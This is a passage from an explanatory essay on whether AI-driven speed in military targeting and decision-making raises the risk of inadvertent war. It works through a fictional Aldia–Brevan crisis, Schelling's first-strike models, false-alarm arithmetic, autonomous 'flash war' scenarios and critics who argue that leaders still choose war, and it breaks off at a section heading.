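# Does faster military and security action driven by AI raise the risk of inadvertent war?

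## What inadvertent war means and what AI speeds up

An inadvertent war is one that neither side set out to fight and that both reached through steps whose consequences they did not foresee. Strategists developed most of the theory during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union feared that a false alarm or a misread move could start a nuclear exchange. Interest has returned because armed forces and security services now use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect and strike faster than people could without it. AI here means software that recognises objects, sorts intelligence and suggests actions. Scholars disagree about whether this added speed makes inadvertent war more likely.

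### One incident, three ways to widen it

Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours, Aldia and Brevan, both claim a mountain valley. One morning a Brevanese air-defence battery shoots down an Aldian surveillance drone, and nobody dies.

Escalation would be deliberate if Aldia's cabinet concluded that it was losing the dispute and ordered an artillery barrage on the battery, knowing that Brevan would see this as escalation but judging it worthwhile. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the American research institute RAND, gives Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War as a classic case, because Germany hoped to strangle the British war economy and accepted the risk of angering neutral states.

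Or Aldia's generals may choose something they consider milder. They destroy an unmanned radar station well behind the battery so that the next drone gets through. But the radar also feeds Brevan's missile warning system, and Brevan's ministers start to wonder what Aldia is trying to hide. This is inadvertent escalation, a deliberate act that the other side takes as more serious than the actor meant. The RAND study's main example is China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950. As United Nations forces drove north, American officials considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had signalled too subtly that it would fight, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, provoked the intervention. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the trigger was the crossing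 of the 38th parallel, far to the south.

Escalation can also be accidental, meaning that it results from an act nobody in authority ordered. For example, a guidance fault could send an Aldian rocket into a Brevanese town, or a frightened lieutenant could open fire without orders. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

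Most real sequences mix the types, as when the bombs on London fell by accident but the reply was deliberate. Johnson (2021) also makes this point in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, using the example of a third party that tampers with a state's nuclear command network, so that the victim mistakes the intrusion for a rival's opening move. The distinctions are still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Threats can deter a government from escalating on purpose, but a government that does not know it is about to cross a line has to be told where the line is. Preventing accidents takes training, reliable equipment and clear orders. The remedies can also conflict. According to the RAND study, measures to deter an enemy's deliberate escalation may make dangerous accidents more likely.

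Inadvertent escalation is only one way an inadvertent war can start, and a war can be inadvertent even if someone ordered every shot. The political scientist Robert Jervis defines inadvertent wars as those that states could have avoided without sacrificing their core values, a definition that many wars might meet. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay from the MIT Center for International Studies, looks instead for conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation, and finds few. Writers therefore disagree about how common inadvertent wars are partly because they define them differently.

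### Why a government that wants peace might strike first

By evening, Brevan's ministers still do not want a war, but they think Aldia may be about to start one. They therefore have to consider pre-emption, which means striking first because they believe an enemy attack is imminent.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of the temptation to strike first. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) wrote, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident or a false alarm is dangerous when it triggers a decision, and leaders will decide in haste only if they believe that going first is much better than going second. If an hour's delay puts them at no disadvantage, they can wait for better evidence. In an earlier paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply the danger.

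Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when both fear war. In Schelling's account, it depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If Brevan keeps its missiles in submarines that Aldia cannot find, its ministers can wait before acting on a doubtful radar report. Because Aldia knows this, it has less reason to fear a panicked launch and can be calmer itself. This complicates the case for disarmament, because a small, exposed arsenal may be more dangerous than a larger one that an enemy cannot destroy. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, Chyba (2020) adds that the situation should also be robust against escalation from false information or breakdowns in command.

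A government with exposed missiles has worse options. It can adopt launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors report an attack, before any weapon has landed. Schelling saw that the owner of a force that can react within fifteen minutes must either use that speed and risk starting a war over a false alarm, or wait and risk losing the force if the alarm is real. A government can also adopt pre-delegation, which means authorizing lower commanders or a machine in advance to use weapons if an attack cuts them off from the capital. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states may do both if they come to doubt the safety of their nuclear forces. Such doubt can also tempt either side to strike first. In the logic Kroenig (2021) sets out in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, leaders may do so because they believe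 they can disarm an opponent or because they expect an opponent to disarm them.

That fear can arise even if nobody plans a disarming attack. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, the political scientist Barry Posen (1982) warned that a large conventional war in Europe between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wished to make. As the RAND study summarises the argument, NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet submarines in the Arctic, including those that carried nuclear missiles. Together, these actions could leave Moscow less able to see an attack coming and with a shrinking force for retaliation, which would give it a reason to use nuclear weapons while it still could. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, treats such pressure as something that naturally accompanies conventional fighting. Aldia's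 strike on the radar creates the same kind of pressure on a smaller scale.

Johnson applies Posen's model to AI and keeps its three causes of inadvertent war. One is the security dilemma, in which what a state does to protect itself often makes others less safe. The others are the fog of war, meaning confusion about what is happening, and military doctrines that favour attack. The underlying problem did not end with the Cold War. Many radars, satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Chinese, Russian and American doctrines appear to place growing emphasis on threatening an adversary's command and warning systems, including these shared ones.

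### Four speeds, and the ones AI changes

"AI makes war faster" can mean at least four different things.

Speed can refer to how fast weapons travel. AI can help engineers design weapons and can guide them in flight, but a missile's flight time depends mostly on its engines and the distance to its target, so better software does not shorten it much.

AI most directly changes how fast sensors and software turn data into targets. Someone has to go through the drone video, radar tracks and intercepted calls, decide that a shape under a net is a launcher, and match it with a weapon in range. Software now does much of this work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, who wrote that AI tools can turn processes that take hours or even days into seconds. Cooper also wrote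 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. By his account, people can reach that decision sooner, but these two claims don't establish how long they take to make it.

The remaining part is how fast commanders decide. AI affects this directly when software ranks an officer's options or when a force lets a machine fire without human approval. It also affects it indirectly by giving commanders more decisions to make. A colonel who used to receive five proposed targets a day and now receives fifty must either spend less time on each or let most of them wait.

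Governments also need time to deliberate and to talk to each other. Ministers must meet, allies want a say, and someone has to reach the other capital and be believed. AI may translate a message or summarise the intelligence for the meeting, but it does not make a rival trust what it hears. Schelling described how hard this can be even after the danger has passed. When two states are both on high alert, whichever relaxes first is briefly exposed. They need a way to negotiate a joint stand-down quickly, and preferably some thought beforehand about what it would look like. Such an arrangement would be a confidence-building measure, which is a step rivals agree on to prevent misunderstanding, such as a hotline or a notification rule. A fast line is not enough by itself. Beijing's warnings in 1950 failed because Washington misread them, and a quicker channel might have carried the same unclear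 message.

Tempo is the rate at which a force or service completes the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Decision time is the time a responsible person has between a warning and the last moment when a response is possible. A faster tempo does not necessarily shorten decision time.

The effect of faster software on a leader depends on which side's work it speeds up and on what she would lose by waiting. Suppose an Aldian missile takes 15 minutes to reach Brevan's silos. Brevan's radar crews need 6 minutes to confirm that it is a missile, and launching Brevan's own missiles takes 4 minutes. Brevan's president must therefore give the order by minute 11, which leaves her 5 minutes to decide. If software cuts confirmation to 1 minute, Brevan's response is faster and she has 10 minutes, twice as long to think. Now suppose that Aldia has the software instead and uses it to plan its strikes,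 so that two days of visible preparation shrink to two hours. Brevan loses most of the two days in which its diplomats could have telephoned. If Brevan's retaliatory missiles are safe at sea, the president can wait until after the impact, and the difference between 5 minutes and 10 hardly matters.

### Software that advises and weapons that fire

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends actions to a person who decides. In Aldia's headquarters, the software might put the radar station at the top of a list of targets, and a general would approve the strike. An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it with little or no human input. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade made up of such weapons, set to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a fixed distance. If the weapons work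 as intended and the approaching fleet knows it, the blockade acts as a tripwire and is fairly stable. If the weapons are reliable but the warning has not got through, only the fleet is unsure what will happen if it comes that close. If the fleet believes the warning but nobody has properly tested the weapons, the defender is in effect bluffing. If the weapons are unpredictable and the warning has also failed, neither side can be sure of the outcome.

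Two forces that both use autonomous weapons could get into a flash war, fighting that escalates through automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. Decision-support systems cannot produce a flash war as long as a person really does decide between one strike and the next, but the person may not really be deciding. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call this a gap because leaving the software out assumes that advice leaves human judgement intact. They argue that the software raises the pace and number of decisions and that its output is hard to check independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make the problem worse.

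The advice is also better on some subjects than on others. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A system might therefore forecast very well where a rocket will land but have little basis for forecasting how Brevan's ministers will interpret the impact, and the risk of inadvertent escalation depends on the second forecast.

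### Peacetime, crisis and war

In peacetime rivalry, states don't expect an imminent attack. They buy weapons, watch each other, hunt spies and militants, and defend their networks. A mistake made at speed can still cause an incident, but there is usually time to investigate it. AI has a larger effect on how states prepare for war. If Brevan comes to believe that Aldian software can find its mobile missiles, it may adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation long before any crisis, which would make the situation more dangerous the next time a drone falls in the valley.

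A crisis begins when both sides think war may be close. At that point, decision time and the advantage of striking first matter most, and Schelling's argument fully applies. His remedy also applies, because leaders who can safely wait may discover that the alarm was false.

Once a war is under way, the danger is that it spreads to new territory or new participants, or becomes nuclear. Posen developed his argument for this setting. Speed has a more mixed effect here than in a crisis. A force that finds targets faster can hit more radars and command posts in a day, including some whose nuclear role it does not know about. But if speed also ends the war sooner, there are fewer days in which something can go wrong. In Schram's formal model from *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, conventional strength affects both the balance of power and how long a conflict lasts, and the length affects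 the likelihood of an accidental nuclear exchange. Trinkunas and Lin note that drones, cyber operations and hypersonic missiles in the war between Russia and Ukraine have so far not contributed to nuclear escalation, though they think it is too early to draw a firm lesson.

There are three views on how AI affects these risks. Johnson and others hold that faster action makes inadvertent war more likely, because it leaves less time to catch errors and gives rivals more reason to strike first. The second view is that leaders still choose whether to go to war, however fast their armies act. The MIT essay stresses that leaders authorise nearly all wars, and Kroenig wants geopolitics back at the centre of the analysis. The third view is that speed can give leaders more time, or that its effect depends on conditions such as the safety of each side's nuclear forces. Trinkunas and Lin describe how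 this could happen, although they and their fellow contributors are pessimistic about the short to medium term. The three views disagree on four questions of fact: whether AI leaves leaders with less time or only shortens the work done below them; whether people under time pressure still notice when a machine's advice is wrong; whether automated systems that face each other escalate in ways their owners did not want; and whether fast counterterrorism, counter-espionage or cyber defence can set off a war between states.

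## The view that faster action makes inadvertent war more likely

The political scientist Michael Horowitz gave this view its best-known name in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. GovAI's summary of a talk on the same work, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, highlights that autonomous weapons may operate faster and may leave people with less control over what happens on the battlefield. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies the argument to nuclear-armed states. Armed forces want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent has finished deciding. A government that expects to face such a force may fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, which gives it a reason to adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation. Hypersonic missiles could have a similar effect, but Horowitz thinks AI is different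 because it combines speed with the risk of automation bias.

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer worry most about weapons that fight each other without human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) concludes that such weapons would make crises less stable and escalation more likely. Johnson is more concerned with psychology, and expects compressed decisions to make each side react faster to the other, leaving fewer options and less time to calm things down. Together, these writers describe three routes to a war that nobody intended. A leader may act on a false alarm because there is no time to check it, a leader may strike because waiting looks too dangerous, or automated forces may start fighting before any leader has made a decision.

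### Less time to check an alarm

Suppose Brevan's ministers think there is a 0.1% chance that Aldia will attack on a given tense morning. Their warning sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of mornings when no attack is coming. If the alarm sounds that morning, the chance of an attack is about 9%, not the 99% that the sensor's detection rate might suggest.

This is because quiet mornings vastly outnumber attacks. In 100,000 mornings, Aldia would attack on 100, and the sensor would detect 99 of those attacks. It would also give 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 mornings, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms would be real.

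Now suppose the ministers wait for a second sensor that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first one's. It would also sound for 98 of the 99 real attacks, but for only 10 of the 999 false alarms. If it sounds, the chance of an attack is 98 in 108, or about 91%. If it does not, the chance drops back to about 0.1%, the same as before any alarm. A government that acts before the second reading does so when the chance of an attack is only 9%.

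A second sensor helps much less if it shares the first one's errors. If half of the first sensor's false alarms come from glare that also sets off the second, two alarms together mean only about a 16% chance of attack. AI could create such shared errors. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train warning software on simulated data, since there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Two programs trained on the same simulations may well make the same mistakes. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists the shortage of real data among the pessimists' reasons for distrusting automation in nuclear systems. With so little real data, nobody can be confident that the false-alarm rate is 1%. If it is 3%, a single alarm means only about a 3% chance of attack.

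Much of Altmann and Sauer's argument depends on the value of checking a warning twice. The United States and the Soviet Union both received false warnings of nuclear attack, and people found the errors by checking again. They had time to do so because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov checked with ground radar before telling his superiors that a satellite warning was a malfunction. Altmann and Sauer fear that armed forces competing to act faster will abandon this kind of double-checking because, in purely tactical terms, a person who stops to reconsider causes a delay.

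Haste may also make people worse at using the evidence they have. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, more deliberate reasoning, and argues that speed pushes leaders towards intuitive judgement. Johnson adds that leaders in a modern crisis must cope with far more information, much of it unreliable, and that an overloaded person falls back on mental shortcuts. If so, a minister with five minutes to decide has even less time to weigh the options, since part of it goes on working out which reports to believe.

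Faster software could instead deliver the second check sooner. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green acknowledge that automation could give decision-makers more time, but they worry that a government afraid of a quick defeat may not use that time to check.

### Fear of losing fast

How sure a government should be of an attack before it strikes first depends on how the loss from starting a war compares with the loss from being attacked. Suppose Brevan's ministers assign a loss to each outcome, with zero for peace. If they strike first, they start a war and lose *a*, whether or not Aldia was about to attack. If they wait, they lose nothing when no attack is coming and *b* when Aldia strikes first. If they believe the chance of attack is *p*, their expected loss from waiting is *p* × *b*. Striking first therefore has the smaller expected loss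 when *p* × *b* is greater than *a*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

If *a* is 60 and *b* is 80, the ministers should strike only if they think an attack is more than 75% likely. If *b* rises to 120, the threshold drops to 50%.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, states an equivalent rule in terms of odds, based on the loss from wrongly attacking and the loss from wrongly failing to attack. With the first set of numbers, a needless attack means a loss of 60 and a mistaken wait means an extra loss of 20, so the ministers need odds of three to one that an attack is coming before they strike. With the second set, both errors mean a loss of 60, so they need only even odds. The threshold falls this far because the extra loss from a mistaken wait triples, although the loss from suffering the first blow rises only by half.

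The rule also explains why retaliatory forces that can survive an attack reduce the pressure to strike first. If Brevan would be no worse off letting Aldia go first, *a* and *b* are equal, so the threshold is 100%, and no alarm can make Brevan that certain of an attack.

AI might raise *b*, or at least ministers' estimate of it, for several reasons. Horowitz and colleagues describe how this could happen in a conventional war. An autonomous aircraft may react sooner than a piloted one, and many small advantages like this could add up to a faster campaign. The slower side might then fall so far behind that it could no longer tell when it was about to lose. They think this could undermine what they call "the security of time", and that leaders who fear for their regime or their nuclear command might escalate before it is too late. At a seminar described in Sullivan's *NTI Seminar*, Horowitz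 said that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker victory but also quicker defeat, and that fear of defeat could lead nuclear-armed states to automate their ability to strike first.

A state's threshold for using force depends on what it believes about an adversary's AI, even if the belief is wrong. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often relying on outdated or inaccurate projections, and compares this with Soviet worries about a missile gap. Johnson also draws on prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A leadership that thinks it is about to lose its deterrent, or its hold on power, may take risks that it would not take to gain territory.

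AI could also lower *a* by reducing what a side loses by striking first. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms of small autonomous drones would do this because they put no pilots at risk, could cost little, and are hard to stop when they approach a target from many directions at once. These features favour the side that attacks first. If *a* falls from 60 to 40 while *b* stays at 80, the threshold again drops from 75% to 50%. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms could attack the antennas and sensors on which nuclear forces depend. Even if an attacker had little confidence that such a strike would work, the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

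Johnson argued in an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that AI alone is unlikely to change the strategic balance. Johnson expected it to add to the destabilising effects of advanced weapons that states already have, mainly by speeding up warfare and leaving less time for decisions.

### How each side's fear feeds the other's

So far Brevan has been deciding alone. But Aldia's ministers can do the same sums, and they know that Brevan's threshold has fallen.

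Schelling illustrates the problem with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would gladly let him. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. A small temptation to strike first seems able to grow without limit as each side reasons about the other's reasoning.

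Schelling tested this intuition with a formal model and found that it often fails. In the model, each side scores 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack together. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, perhaps because an officer disobeys or a machine breaks down, and both sides know that chance. If it is 20% for each, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait. If it is 80% for each, waiting is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. Fear does not build up step by step between these two cases. When the chance is low enough, each side can see that the other has no reason to strike, so the chain of "he thinks that I think" never starts. If the chance for even one side passes 50%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well.

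Fear of each other should not lead two calm governments into war if both know the risks. This is a serious problem for the claim that such fear must escalate.

But Schelling also found two conditions in which fear does feed on itself. One is nervousness. If the burglar's fear makes his hand shake, and the householder sees it and becomes more frightened, each becomes more likely to shoot even though neither has decided to. The other is a fallible warning system, which can have this effect even if nobody panics. Such a system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A government that demands less evidence before responding will miss fewer bombers but respond to more false alarms. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will therefore usually accept less evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a sound reason to be more afraid and to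 lower its own standard of evidence too. In Schelling's model, this process may level off or keep escalating, depending on the values assumed.

If Brevan's crews respond only when both sensors sound, they will launch by mistake on 1 quiet morning in 10,000 and miss about 2% of real attacks. If they respond to the first sensor alone, they will launch by mistake on 1 quiet morning in 100 and miss 1% of real attacks. Not waiting for the second sensor therefore lets them catch about one percentage point more of real attacks, but makes them a hundred times more likely to start a war by mistake.

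Governments most likely decide in advance to launch on warning after a single alarm because they fear they would have no time to wait for a second sensor. The same fear leads them to pre-delegate, which means giving commanders the authority to launch before a crisis begins. Frightened governments like both measures because they make retaliation more certain, but the measures also make a mistaken launch more likely, and the target country would experience that launch as a surprise attack.

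Horowitz and colleagues warn that a state frightened by machine-speed war might also automate more of its launch process, raise its alert level or adopt pre-emption as doctrine. They argue that an accident would then escalate more easily, because there would be fewer steps between an incident and a launch. They also note that automation can be helpful when one side adopts it but harmful when both do. A government that processes warnings faster gains time to think, but if both sides use their software to strike faster, each may have less time.

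Both sides would be better off if they agreed to require more evidence of an attack before firing, but such an agreement is hard to enforce. As Schelling points out, an inspector can see a radar but may not be able to see how much evidence its owner will require in a crisis. That depends partly on instructions and partly on how long frightened people will wait. If the standard of evidence is a number in software, the owner can also change it in a moment.

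### Weapons that react to each other

In a flash war, software would escalate the fighting without a minister's decision. Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two rivals have placed swarms of autonomous weapons close together. If one swarm fires first, the other may not survive to reply, so its software has to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, either by taking evasive action or by shooting back. The sign could be a sudden manoeuvre, a malfunction, or sunlight that the software mistakes for the flame of a rocket.

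Suppose Aldian and Brevanese drones patrol opposite sides of a disputed valley. A Brevanese drone swerves to avoid a bird. The Aldian software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and jams the drone's radio. The Brevanese software treats jamming as a sign that missiles will follow, so its nearest drones fire missiles. Aldia's ground batteries then shell the place the missiles came from. Every program has followed its instructions, but by the time the duty officers look at their screens, there is a battle in the valley and each side's records show that the other moved first.

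Something like this has already happened in commerce. Altmann and Sauer recount that in 2011 two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. No harm came of it, because nobody bought the book and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. Markets also have an authority that can halt trading, as happened in the stock-market crash of May 2010. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compared markets with war in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). Scharre pointed out that battlefields lack such circuit breakers, and made the same point in a later interview with 80,000 Hours.

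Armed forces can and do test their own drones thoroughly, but this may not reveal these problems, because they cannot test their drones in combination with the enemy's. Aldia does not have Brevan's software, and Brevan has every reason to keep it secret, since anyone who knew exactly how it responds could trick it. A joint exercise would reveal the weaknesses that each side wants to hide. Aldia can build an imitation of Brevan's swarm and practise against that, but the imitation will be based on guesses. Brevan may also keep some settings for wartime, or update the software the night before. Altmann and Sauer go further and argue that even with full knowledge nobody could work out every possible outcome in advance, because the two systems can affect each other in too many ways.

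People also have this problem, since no army can rehearse a battle with the enemy's real soldiers. But Scharre thinks people cope better with vague instructions. A commander can tell a patrol that it may defend itself but must not start a war, and the soldiers will have some idea of what that means even in an unforeseen situation. Scharre allows that AI systems might grasp the consequences in the same way, but he is not sure they would.

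Despite the danger, each side has a reason to take people out of the decision, whatever the other does. Suppose an operator's approval takes five seconds. By removing its operators, Aldia gains a five-second advantage if Brevan has kept its own, and avoids a five-second disadvantage if Brevan has removed them. Both would be safer if both kept the delay, but neither can rely on the other to do so, and a drone that needs permission to fire looks the same from the outside as one that does not. Removing the operator also makes a weapon harder to jam, because it no longer needs a radio link.

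Officials have openly discussed this pressure. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But according to Altmann and Sauer, Work also said that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how best to compete. Scharre quotes Work more bluntly asking how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. Scharre calls the result an arms race in speed. Armies could join it reluctantly, much as trading firms had to keep up with faster rivals.

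Some factors reduce this risk. Scharre finds a strong belief among American officers that people should stay in control, and expects it to take decades before machines fight on a large scale without them. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the fear of weapons destroying their own side gives commanders a reason to keep a person involved. They also limit their claim to rivals that both have autonomous weapons, because the loop requires such weapons on both sides.

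A flash war also has to escalate before it becomes a real war. If the fight in the valley destroys forty drones and kills nobody, the two governments can still stop. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the greater danger is the machines hitting a command post or network that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy's ministers would then have to decide whether the strike was an accident or the start of a disarming attack, probably with very little time and with one alarm already raised.

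### When a single alarm is enough

If those ministers reasoned correctly, they would wait, even if they had to decide quickly and without a second sensor. One alarm means a 9% chance of attack, which is far below both the 75% threshold and the 50% threshold of a government that fears a quick defeat. Speed can lead to war here only if the ministers also misread the evidence or were already afraid.

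A minister who hears that the sensor is 99% accurate could mistake this for a 99% chance of an attack, and so cross both thresholds at once. Automation bias would also make the minister more likely to trust the warning. In a calmer setting an adviser might explain the error, but that also takes time.

Fear raises ministers' estimate of the chance of attack before any alarm sounds. If the crisis has already led them to put that chance at 1% instead of 0.1%, the same single alarm raises it to 50%, which is enough to bring a government with the lower threshold to the point of striking. A government with the 75% threshold would have to start from about 3%. A leader who fears a fast defeat therefore needs only about a third as much prior suspicion for one alarm to be decisive.

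These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has real ones. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that it was too early in states' adoption of AI in their nuclear forces to judge its effect from evidence. The arithmetic can still show which combinations would be dangerous, and one of the worst involves no misreading.

Suppose that Aldia and Brevan have identical sensors, and that each puts the chance of a deliberate attack by the other at 0.1% a morning. Each must also allow for an attack by mistake, and how likely that is depends on how many alarms the other side waits for before attacking.

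| Rule that both sides follow | Chance that the other side attacks on a given morning | Chance of attack after one alarm | Best choice with a 75% threshold | Best choice with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond only after two alarms | 0.11% | about 10% | Wait | Wait |
| Respond after one alarm | 1.1% | about 52% | Wait | Strike |

If both sides wait for a second alarm, each is right to keep waiting. With the 75% threshold, this is the only arrangement that makes sense, and a government that had adopted the one-alarm rule in a panic would do better to drop it. With the 50% threshold, if both sides adopt the one-alarm rule, each is right to strike after a single alarm because the other would, even though neither wants a war or has miscalculated. A false rumour can start the same process. If Aldia wrongly believes that Brevan has stopped waiting for its second sensor, Aldia's best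 choice after one alarm is still to strike. Brevan will find it hard to disprove the rumour because its rule exists only in the orders it has given its crews.

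## The view that wars are chosen, and what the historical record shows

Aldia and Brevan end up in this position only if at least one of them might go to war on a single alarm. Critics of the speed argument doubt that governments would. They argue that leaders know a mistaken war could ruin them, so they keep the power to stop. They think the speed at which software finds a radar station matters little, because someone still has to decide whether the radar is worth a war, and people usually decide that it isn't.

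### Why leaders keep a way out

The political scientist Reiter (2025) makes the fullest case for this view in *Untied Hands*, which argues against an idea of Schelling's. During the Cold War the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend its allies, although carrying out the threat could have led to its own destruction. Schelling suggested that a state could make such a threat believable by tying its hands, which means making it impossible or very damaging to back down. It could post a few soldiers where an attack would kill them, stake its reputation on a treaty, or hand the decision to a machine. It could also practise brinkmanship, deliberately creating a risk that a crisis will get out of control so that the other side gives way first.

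Reiter argues that states almost never do these things. A state that ties its hands makes its threats more believable, but it loses the chance to stay out of the wrong war, which since 1945 could be a nuclear one. Reiter writes in the book's *Introduction* that every alliance treaty since 1945 leaves its members some room to stay out of a fight. He also searched two data sets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states for cases where brinkmanship had worked, and found only the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he counts as a partial exception. He allows for other exceptions. President Lyndon Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam, though Reiter thinks this was unusual.

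Reiter sees the same caution in the crises of 2025. Iran attacked an American base that it knew had missile defences, but not the American warships in the Persian Gulf. Reiter describes the fighting between India and Pakistan as border clashes. That description understates the danger, since India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan, but both governments stopped after a few days.

If leaders dislike giving up control, they should especially dislike giving it to software. The strategist Herman Kahn noticed this distaste early in the nuclear age, when he discussed a Doomsday Machine that would answer an attack by destroying humanity. In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine reproduces, Kahn admits he had worried that some colonel would draw up a requirement for one, but to his surprise, everyone rejected the idea.

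The Soviet Union did build something similar, a system called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Blair (1993) described it as a way to launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed the top commanders, and wrote that American intelligence had tracked a test of it in November 1984. In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, Reiter denies that Perimeter let a computer start a war. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully operational. In most accounts, after detecting an attack, the system would look for a response from the General Staff and, if none came, pass launch authority to people lower in the chain of command. Engadget's *Hitting the Books* says the decision would have fallen to a junior officer in a bunker.

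If those accounts are right, Reiter is correct about the computer. But Soviet leaders had arranged for a junior officer to decide on nuclear war with nobody left to consult. They accepted this form of pre-delegation because they feared a sudden strike would paralyse their forces.

Reiter's argument doesn't account for their motive. His evidence is that governments seldom give up control to make a threat more convincing, but a government that automates because it fears losing a war within hours isn't trying to convince anyone. It would still want to avoid a war it doesn't want, but it would have to weigh that against the danger of a quick defeat. Leaders can also lose control without deciding to give it up. Suppose an Aldian minister has always relied on being able to call off an operation after the first day. If faster targeting lets the army destroy Brevan's radars on the first day, she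 can still call off the operation afterward, but that power is much less useful because the radars are already gone.

### What automation needs in order to work

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) doubts that armies can automate war as fully as people hope or fear. He draws on economics to argue that a decision requires data, a prediction, a judgement about which outcome is better, and an action. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. A ride-hailing company has both, since it has records of many earlier trips and knows that the passenger wants to arrive. An army has few wars to learn from, its enemy is trying to deceive it, and its own government may disagree about what the war is for.

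Lindsay argues that companies have institutions that armies lack, meaning shared rules, standards and procedures that keep data reliable and settle disputes about aims. He therefore expects military AI to work best where military life most resembles civilian life, as in logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis, and to disappoint in combat. He also points out that machine learning works best when the patterns it has learned change slowly, so AI that sped up war would make its own predictions less reliable.

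Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The plan relied on automation because people could not react fast enough. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its advisory panel on computing because he thought nobody could write software for the system that would work reliably the first time it was used. The programmers would have to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys looked like, and they could not test the system under realistic conditions. Armed forces had usually made their software reliable by repairing it in the field, sometimes flying programmers out to ships by helicopter, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

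Officers also have practical reasons to be careful. They fear for their own troops, and they want weapons that work and that they control, because they cannot plan around a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Horowitz agrees that armed forces are often conservative about new capabilities, but he also thinks that people tend to expect too much of a technology early on, before they have learned its limits. An army may then wrongly believe that it has a reliable weapon under control. Caution will keep out weapons that officers know to be unreliable, but it gives less protection against one that has passed its tests and will fail in conditions nobody tested.

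Lindsay's argument is partly dated because he treats AI as automated prediction, which describes the systems of 2023 better than later ones that can plan and carry out long tasks. Data from real wars are still scarce, and there are still disputes over aims. But even if he is right about these limits, AI could raise the tempo of war. He considers intelligence analysis a promising use of AI, and much of the work of finding targets is intelligence analysis. An army could therefore find targets far faster without understanding its enemy's intentions any better. Lindsay also expects enemies facing automated forces to corrupt those forces' data or avoid direct battle, leading to longer conflicts with more suffering for civilians.

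### Three wars out of 67

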